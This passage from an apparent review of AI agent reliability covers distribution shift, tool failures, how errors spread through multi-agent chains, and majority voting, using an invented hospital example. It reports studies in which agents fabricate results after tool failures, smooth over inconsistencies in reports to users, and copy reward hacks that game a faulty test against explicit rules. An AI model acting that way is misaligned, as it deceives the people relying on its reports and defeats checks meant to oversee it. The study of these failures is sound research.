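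Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Consistency hardly improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and vary between them.

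More capable models are not necessarily more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as in the example above. More accurate models have appeared since May 2026, and their reliability may have improved too, but these results cannot show whether it has.

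The tests are also far too small to show that an agent meets safety-critical targets. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 26 representative tasks would show only that the failure rate was below about one in nine. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable word wherever they could, so agents run with more random settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

### The changes an agent can meet

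Six kinds of change could affect the invented hospital's agents.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Changed wording | A nurse writes "wt 154#" instead of "weight: 154 lb" |
| Changed or failing tools | The drug database renames a field or stops responding |
| Corrupted observations | The database returns another patient's weight |
| A new domain | The hospital moves the agents from adult wards to a neonatal unit |
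| A world that changes during the task | The patient's kidneys fail after the treatment agent has read the record |
| Effects of the agents' own actions | Yesterday's summary, with its missing unit, becomes part of the record that the agents read today |

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the first four kinds, which they call shifts in queries, tools, observations and domain. They point out that shifts affect agents differently from models that handle each input separately. An image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect how it classifies the next, but when an agent misreads a tool's response, the mistake enters its history and can affect every later decision.

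### Changed wording and faulty instructions

Small changes in wording affect language models even when they are not working as agents. According to *perturber* (2026), which describes software for altering test text, Romanou and colleagues found accuracy losses of up to 12 per cent. A single kind of alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63 per cent of cases. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each agent's task in five ways, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The models varied widely in how well they handled these changes, and the newest generally did modestly better.

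Xu and colleagues altered four things that an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work, and the descriptions of its tools. For each one, they removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or inserted an error, which gave 12 kinds of disturbance. Another model checked that every altered task was still solvable. The agent could get missing information by asking a simulated user.

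Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from the Toolathlon benchmark, which covers work across several software applications. Each model attempted every task once undisturbed and once with each disturbance. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
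|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

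DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best undisturbed score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it when conditions were disturbed. A hospital that chose its model by undisturbed score could therefore pick one of the most fragile. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and, with only ten models, not statistically significant. A model's robustness on one benchmark also hardly predicted its robustness on the other.

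The most harmful disturbance depended on the type of work. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did by far the most damage, although the agent only had to ask for it. On APEX-Agents, the damage was spread more evenly, and faulty procedures and irrelevant additions were among the most harmful disturbances. Each undisturbed score is based on 25 tasks, so one task can change it by about four points, and small differences between models mean little.

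Disturbances can also make an agent use more text without causing it to fail. One model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73 per cent more text on average in its successful disturbed runs. A few very long runs accounted for the increase, and the median hardly changed. In an urgent case, a correct order may come too late if it follows a long series of retries.

### Tools that fail loudly or quietly

A tool can fail visibly, by returning an error message, or silently, by returning output that looks normal. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and error responses with a probability of 0.2. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy, which suggests they can work around many visible, temporary failures.

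In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of runs with a faulty tool. Between 6 and 26 per cent of the runs ended with the agent confidently reporting a result it had never obtained. The fabrication began when the agent first received bad data and accepted it, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents completed the task in 39.9 per cent of trials when a tool was missing and 60.4 per cent when a tool silently returned corrupted data. The second rate was not reliably different from the rate with no fault, so a developer who looked only at task completion would see no problem. Yet the agents missed the corruption in 41 per cent of trials, and in some of those they smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. In the hospital, a missing tool might delay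 an order, but a corrupted patient weight might produce a wrong order that looks right.

Agents also often accept wrong results from tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model acting as an assistant. On average, the agents adopted 68.0 per cent of the wrong search results and more than a third of the wrong results from each of the other two tools. The wrong results frequently replaced correct answers that the agents had given without any tool.

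False documentation can do more harm than a missing tool because it causes no error message. When Xu and colleagues rewrote a tool's description to make it misleading, Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21.1 percentage points. It fell by 5.3 points when they removed a tool and by 4.3 points when they added a fake one. These figures come from one model and about 20 alterations of each kind.

Lv and colleagues found a similar result when they kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now superseded model, fell by 29.8 percentage points compared with unchanged conditions. After the researchers trained it on examples in which every tool worked as expected, the drop was 50.4 points. The trained model seemed to rely on memorised names rather than on the descriptions.

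In another test, the agent moved to a new domain, from looking up addresses to registering medical patients. The steps had the same underlying structure, but the requests, tools and responses all changed. A version of the model trained to imitate worked examples lost considerable accuracy, while one trained by trial and reward held up better.

### A world that changes during the task

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The agent handles scheduling requests for 90 turns and can choose among three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at a time, and the working group can change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. Calls to the other groups return a plain failure notice, so the agent has the evidence it needs to switch.

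Ye ran each of four models 16 times and saved the state of every run before the later changes. Each run could then continue from that point in several ways, including with no change. The table shows the share of turns the agents completed after turn 40.

| Model | Working tools stay the same | A group that had never worked before takes over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
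| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

The two continuations share the same history, so the gap between them is good evidence that the change caused the failures. GPT-5.5 did best partly because it often called several groups at once. This is harmless when an agent is looking up free times in a calendar, but the order agent could not safely send the same prescription through three systems.

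Ye also measured how well each agent concentrated on the working tools by multiplying the shares of calls that went to them after each change. An agent that sent half its calls to working tools after each of two changes would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, even if it completed every turn. An instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but barely helped the other two models.

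*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game that combines several kinds of change. The agent had to collect keys and reach a door, but it saw only the nearby squares and saw some of them incorrectly. Conditions changed every 25 steps, and the agent's movements became less reliable after step 100. The best of five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, won 50 per cent of games on the smallest grid and 38 per cent on the largest.

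The models' ranking changed with grid size, which the researchers interpret as a sign that different strategies suit different kinds of uncertainty. Chance could explain much of the change, because each result comes from 50 games, and a success rate near 50 per cent therefore has a margin of error of about 14 points.

For some changes, preparing in advance matters more than reacting quickly. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put eleven models in charge of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company began with $15 million in cash, and the run ended if it ran out. Each month, the agent could look up information and then choose to reconcile the accounts, try to raise money, or wait.

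Han and colleagues report that 16 per cent of runs lasted to the end, though the survival rates they list for the eleven models average 19 per cent. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favourable to adverse. Two experienced finance professionals survived every run. They built large cash reserves in the first 20 months and reconciled the accounts in 94 per cent of months. GPT-5.4 waited in 99 per cent of months and never survived. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest models, survived 80 per cent of its runs, while a version more than 40 times larger survived 20 per cent.

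The downturn may not fully explain these results. Every run followed the same economic path, with no steady economy for the kind of comparison that Ye's design allows. An agent that does almost nothing for years might run out of money even without a downturn. The models, which also included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

In the finance simulation, the agent's early decisions also change the conditions for every later one. Borrowing, for example, adds cash but raises later monthly costs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives such feedback as one reason distribution shift is especially difficult for agents. None of these experiments separately measures the effect of this feedback. A researcher could measure it by comparing an agent that continues from its own earlier outputs with an identical agent that receives a corrected record each day.

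### Do agents notice that something has changed?

An agent that recognises a change could stop, ask a question or call for help. Calibration alone is not enough to make an agent's stated confidence the warning that developers often hope for. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on each of ten tasks and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not show which three are wrong.

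*Discrimination* measures whether an agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. It matters more to a doctor who has time to review only 20 of the hospital's 200 daily orders. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. Neither metric compares an agent's confidence before and after a shift, so good scores would not show that an agent becomes less confident when it should.

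Xu and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed version of a task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it clearly stated a problem. It never voiced a suspicion that somebody had altered the instructions, context or tool output. The most common initial error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

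This result is striking but narrow, because it concerns only one model, the one that lost the most on APEX-Agents. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any run in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered. Judgements about an agent's behaviour are also somewhat subjective. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two judges had an agreement score of 0.58 when they classified behaviour and 0.91 when they compared answers with the truth. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

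Agents that notice a problem do not always respond well to it. In tests where agents adopted corrupted results at high rates, Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes questioned a corrupted result in their reasoning and even stated the correct answer. Lv and colleagues saw a related failure when a necessary tool broke and no alternative existed. The version of their model trained on examples ignored the error and gave an answer. The version trained with rewards acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then invented an answer. The researchers suggest that this second version had learned to finish tasks no matter what, because every task in its training had a solution.

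How a benchmark scores refusals therefore affects its results. Pan and colleagues would count an agent as behaving reliably when it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Xu and colleagues kept every task solvable, so the agent that stated a problem and gave up counted as a failure. The hospital would usually prefer that failure to a wrong dose stated confidently, as long as someone was available to take over.

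### Can training make agents more robust?

Developers can train agents on noisy tasks as well as clean ones. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added ambiguous requests and faulty tool results to the training of two small models, and increased the difficulty as the models adapted. On a noisy set of retail tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 24.1 to 36.4 per cent. Training by the same basic method without the noise reached 31.8 per cent, so the noise accounted for about 4.6 points of the gain. The models also improved on clean tasks.

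Such training may work only for the kinds of disturbance it includes. Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned model correctly refused only 0.2 per cent of tasks that a fatal tool error had made impossible. Training on a mixture of disturbances raised this to 99.6 per cent. When trained only on recoverable disturbances, the model learned to follow a redirection to a new tool but refused just 1.7 per cent of the impossible tasks. When trained only on fatal errors, it learned to refuse impossible tasks but not to follow redirections.

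That is a serious limitation for safety-critical uses, because developers cannot list every disturbance in advance. Larger models may generalise better from such training, but neither study tested one.

### Groups and safety-critical work

Almost all this evidence concerns single agents. Rabanser and colleagues leave the reliability of groups to future research, and Han and colleagues note that a real finance officer would work with a board and department heads. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing a group in their test with a second language model, where one agent received another's corrupted answer and often adopted it. That test involved only one handover, and the researchers had planted the error.

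None of the experiments took place in real safety-critical work. The agents booked flights, prepared business documents, scheduled meetings or played games, and even the medical registration task was synthetic. The results show that certain weaknesses exist, but not how often agents would fail in a hospital or on an aircraft.

The newest models in these tests include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, but more capable models existed by December 2026. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) also tests GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific tasks, and repeats each condition three times to reduce the effect of chance. The weak trend in Xu and colleagues' results suggests that later models may cope better with change, but this prediction is still untested.

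A group could be more fragile than its members because a single change can affect them all. Suppose each of the hospital's four agents does its step correctly for 99 per cent of orders. If their failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain gets about 96 per cent of orders right. If a new record format lowers each agent to 90 per cent, the chain's figure falls to about 66 per cent. It could be higher if the agents correct one another's mistakes or tend to fail on the same orders. It would be 60 per cent if no two agents failed on the same order.

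## How do errors spread from one agent to another?

An error spreads when one agent passes on a false statement and another agent builds on it. The receiving agent gets plain text that usually doesn't show how sure the sender was or what the sender left out. It tends to accept the text as true, add its own work, and pass on something that looks more finished than what it received. Errors that researchers plant often spread this way, but later agents also correct many errors.

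### How one wrong weight travels

In the invented hospital, the patient's record lists a weight of 154 pounds. The table follows that number down the chain.

| Agent | What it passes on | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "Weight: 154" | The unit is missing |
| Treatment | "Antibiotic, 5 mg per kg. Weight: 154" | The number now sits beside a unit that does not belong to it |
| Dose | "5 mg/kg × 154 kg = 770 mg" | The wrong unit is explicit, and correct arithmetic supports it |
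| Order | "770 mg by infusion" | The weight has disappeared |

A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but the next agent normally receives only the words. The treatment agent therefore cannot tell whether the record agent copied a patient's weight correctly. If the weight was wrong, a pharmacist at the last step would see a well-formed order that no longer includes it.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as *adopting* a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, as the dose agent's does, or if its conclusion depends on the claim, as the order agent's does. Searching the final order for "154 kg" would miss the second kind of adoption.

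The problem may not show up in software logs either. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

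### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues model an error as something that agents catch from their neighbours, meaning the agents whose messages they read. Let β be the probability that a message from an agent with the error persuades the reader, and let s be the probability that a particular neighbour has the error. The reader avoids the error in a given round only by resisting every neighbour:

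- chance of adopting = 1 − (1 − β × s₁) × (1 − β × s₂) × …

For groups in which every agent reads every other, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. If all of an agent's neighbours already have the error, each s equals 1, and the formula gives these results:

| Neighbours with the error | Chance of resisting them all | Chance of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.63² ≈ 0.40 | 60% |
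| 4 | 0.63⁴ ≈ 0.16 | 84% |

The full model also lets an agent drop the error, with probability δ per round:

- s in the next round = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × chance of adopting

The researchers fitted β and δ to experiments with four arrangements.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain of layers, with messages within each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
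| Peer discussion | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A single message was least persuasive in peer discussion, but the error reached almost every agent because each heard it from several others. Agents that took up the error rarely dropped it, and recovery rates were close to zero throughout.

The researchers fitted the model to the observed curves, and it matches them closely. It is a good summary of how the error spread, but its predictions for a new system are untested. It also treats each message as a separate chance to persuade. An agent that resists a claim because it can see the original record would probably resist the fourth repetition too, in which case 84 per cent would be too high.

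In the model, an error that starts with one agent initially grows if β × ρ is greater than the recovery rate δ, where ρ is the *spectral radius* of the network, a measure of how fast the routes for a message multiply. For five agents in peer discussion, ρ is 4, so β × ρ is about 1.5, roughly 60 times δ. In a strictly one-way chain like the hospital's, ρ is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. The model would therefore give no warning, although a single error could still reach the pharmacy.

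### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues tested how an error spreads by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. They tested six widely used frameworks, two for each of three arrangements. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. With a central coordinator, it spread to all the workers once the coordinator had adopted it. In peer discussion, it reached nearly every agent within three messages. Every agent ended up with the error in five of the six frameworks, including some in which one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

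In the two frameworks with a coordinator, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A coordinator can stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but the workers have no similar protection against the coordinator's mistakes.

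These experiments probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually reached the final product in fewer than 12 per cent of runs, but when they presented it as company policy, it usually did so in more than 80 per cent. The hospital's wrong weight similarly looks more authoritative once the dose agent has used it in a correct calculation.

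### What goes wrong in teams that fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures that arose without planted errors, using 1,642 *traces*, or records of agents at work, from seven frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group covers system design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input or failing to ask for clarification. The third covers verification.

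Problems with verification accounted for 23.5 per cent of the failures. Teams stopped too early (6.2 per cent), checked incompletely or not at all (8.2 per cent), or checked and reached the wrong verdict (9.1 per cent). Later papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), often quote 21.3 per cent, a figure from an earlier version with just over 200 traces.

Better checking could prevent more than 23.5 per cent of failures, because a check can also catch an error that began in the design or in a message. The checks would have to be thorough, though, and Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers often made only superficial ones, such as confirming that a program compiled. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised one agent team's success rate by 15.6 per cent.

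The traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The teams also shared an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Agents that belong to different organisations and keep private memories can fail in further ways. For example, one agent may never discover that another has an ability the task needs.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied discussions in which agents exchange answers over several rounds (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). They analysed 3,211 discussions that ended with a wrong answer, out of 7,300 runs on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. In 94.9 per cent of these 3,211 discussions, the agents failed to recover from an error or a disagreement, and 83.4 per cent had a problem in how the group reached agreement.

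The first percentage is of limited use, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error. A comparison with 500 successful discussions is more useful. The labellers were not told which discussions had succeeded.

| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
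| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in both groups, and 91.2 per cent of the successful discussions contained at least one error. The groups differed in whether the agents corrected the mistakes. Problems with agreement became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

An early mistake may persist partly because of the order in which information arrives. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had single agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The agents held on to early wrong beliefs even as contrary evidence appeared. When the researchers reordered the investigation to follow the path from symptom to cause, without adding any information, the agents' scores for reaching the right diagnosis in most runs improved by 14 to 70 per cent.

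### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

In Pitre and colleagues' study, 20.7 per cent of discussions turned an initially wrong majority into a right one, while only 3.6 per cent did the reverse. Discussion therefore corrected far more group answers than it spoiled, but about two thirds of the initially wrong majorities stayed wrong.

The effect of discussion varied widely by subject. On medical exam questions, an initially wrong majority reached the right answer in 56.2 per cent of all discussions and stayed wrong in 36.6 per cent. On ethical questions, discussion changed 12.3 per cent of group answers from right to wrong and 3.3 per cent from wrong to right. Across all subjects, a lone agent with the right answer changed the outcome in 5.8 per cent of discussions and failed to do so in 13.5 per cent.

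Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, but increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. All the agents used open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that they may even correct one another less, because their more persuasive explanations encourage others to defer.

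*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) offers what looks like the best evidence that chains of agents can dilute errors. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split every answer into separate claims and gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 for *hallucination*, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

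In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Between one agent and the next, 54.6 per cent of the tracked claims became more accurate or less risky, and 7.3 per cent became worse. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2 per cent of claims, some of which had been true. Deleting doubtful statements can also remove good information, such as a rare allergy mentioned only once in a patient's notes.

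The score may also have fallen simply because LLaMA-3-70B hallucinates less than GPT-5.3 on this measure, whether or not it sees earlier answers. Each model seems to have kept the same position in every chain, since the average score for all of GPT-5.3's answers exactly matches the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the average for third agents. The researchers would have to rotate the models through the positions to separate the two explanations.

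Checking each step's output before passing it on can help stop errors from spreading. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (2025) observes that workflows generally assume each subtask's output is reliable, and that this assumption often fails in practice. Its method accepts a short piece of text only if several different models consistently support it, and otherwise splits the task into smaller parts. Accuracy rose by up to 30 per cent over existing systems.

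### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams of separate agents and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. Single agents in the study failed 53.4 per cent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often, and a figure of 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit. If n agents work on separate subtasks and their errors are independent, the team's failure probability is at most n times that of one agent.

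The figures instead estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, from the amount of text in the agents' traces. Kim and colleagues define a separate measure for wrong answers, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The last column of the table shows this ratio, calculated from their average success rates.

| Arrangement | Amplification of work | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
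|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer discussion | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and peer discussion | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range for this ratio, about 1.1 to 1.3. On either calculation, the arrangements differ modestly. Work amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

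The 17.2 figure also cannot describe errors passing between agents, because the separate agents never exchanged messages. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so any agent's mistake could go straight into the result.

The study's data on factual errors are more relevant. On average, teams in which a coordinator or peers cross-checked the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while agents working separately made 4.6 per cent more. Cross-checking was less effective against numerical mistakes such as wrong unit conversions, the kind that doubled the hospital patient's dose. Single agents had a numerical error rate of 20.9 to 24.1 per cent. The rate was 18.3 per cent with either a coordinator or peer discussion, but 26.4 per cent with both, as rounding errors passed between agents.

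### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, or passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer it expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

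Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In the first team experiment, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Among single agents, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and without that sentence.

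Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label, nearly all copied it if the label was "accepted", and most still copied it if the label was "rejected". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown them (34 per cent) also cheated. This result is harder to interpret because the share of agents that cheated when the record was empty ranged from almost none to 44 per cent, depending on the model and its instructions.

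Vaid suggests that agents copy because acceptance seems to act as permission and because the code shows them a method that works. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Something similar could happen in a hospital whose pharmacy software accepts an order only if a field labelled "weight confirmed" contains "yes". If one agent fills in the field without confirming the weight, other agents that read its accepted orders may learn to do the same.

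Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Repeated exposure had less effect than the adoption formula would predict. One accepted cheat cut the share of GPT-5.6-terra agents that followed the rule from 83 to 42 per cent, roughly halving it. After three cheats, 32 per cent still followed the rule, compared with the 11 per cent or so expected if each further cheat had halved the share again.

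Several results show that the spread has limits:

- Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.
- When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.
- Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, against 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record). If a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.
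- Honest agents' warnings in the team chat helped, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had accepted it.

Vaid changed one feature at a time, so the experiments establish cause and effect unusually well, but their scope is narrow. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, about four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also broke an explicit rule, whereas the hospital's dose agent made an honest mistake about a unit.

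Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. No one has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

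## When does a vote among redundant agents reduce failures?

A designer can give several agents the same task and use the most common answer, since agents that work separately cannot copy one another's mistakes. Such a vote reduces failures if each agent is usually right and the agents rarely fail on the same inputs. The second condition is harder to meet. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs fail together far more often than chance would predict, although voting still improved reliability on average.

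### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose the invented hospital has three dose agents compute every order. Each is wrong with probability p, and their failures are independent. The vote fails if two or more agents are wrong:

- exactly two wrong: 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three can be the agent that is right
- all three wrong: p³
- the vote fails: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.05, this is 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, so voting would cut the error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The proportional benefit grows as the agents improve, because the formula is close to 3p² when p is small. If each agent failed once in a thousand orders, the vote would fail about once in 330,000.

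In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a more general result, now called the *jury theorem*. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options and that each independently has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and its chance of being right falls towards zero. For example, if three agents were each wrong 60 per cent of the time, their majority would be wrong 65 per cent of the time.

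Developers already use votes to improve a single language model by sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this method raised accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that it works for slips in reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, but not for gaps in knowledge, which lead every sample to the same mistake. They know of no measure that would let a developer predict which kind of error will occur.

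### Why separately written programs fail together

*N-version programming* applies the same idea to conventional software. Several teams separately write programs from one specification, and the system takes a vote of the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Early supporters had expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes.

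Their model considers all the programs that teams might write from the specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, which measures how hard the input is. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system receives in use gives:

- one program fails: p = average of θ
- two programs both fail: average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

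The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate.

The hospital's records might fall into two classes. In the table, 90 per cent are easy and 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because the hard ones mix pounds and kilograms. Within each class, the agents fail independently.

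| Records | One agent fails | Two agents both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hard (10%) | 41% | 16.8% | 36.6% |
| All records | 5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Prediction if all failures were independent | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |

The vote reduces failures by about a quarter, whereas the simple formula predicts a sevenfold reduction. One agent's failure is evidence that the record is hard, so the chance that a second agent also fails rises from 5 to 34 per cent.

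Adding agents can make the vote less reliable. Suppose 5 per cent of records are misleading, and each agent fails on 81 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. A single agent is again wrong 5 per cent of the time. A panel of three is wrong on 4.6 per cent of orders and a panel of five on 4.7 per cent. A very large panel would be wrong on 5 per cent, because its majority would nearly always get the misleading records wrong.

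### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If teams use two different methods, A and B, each method has its own measure of difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the resulting formula:

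- both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

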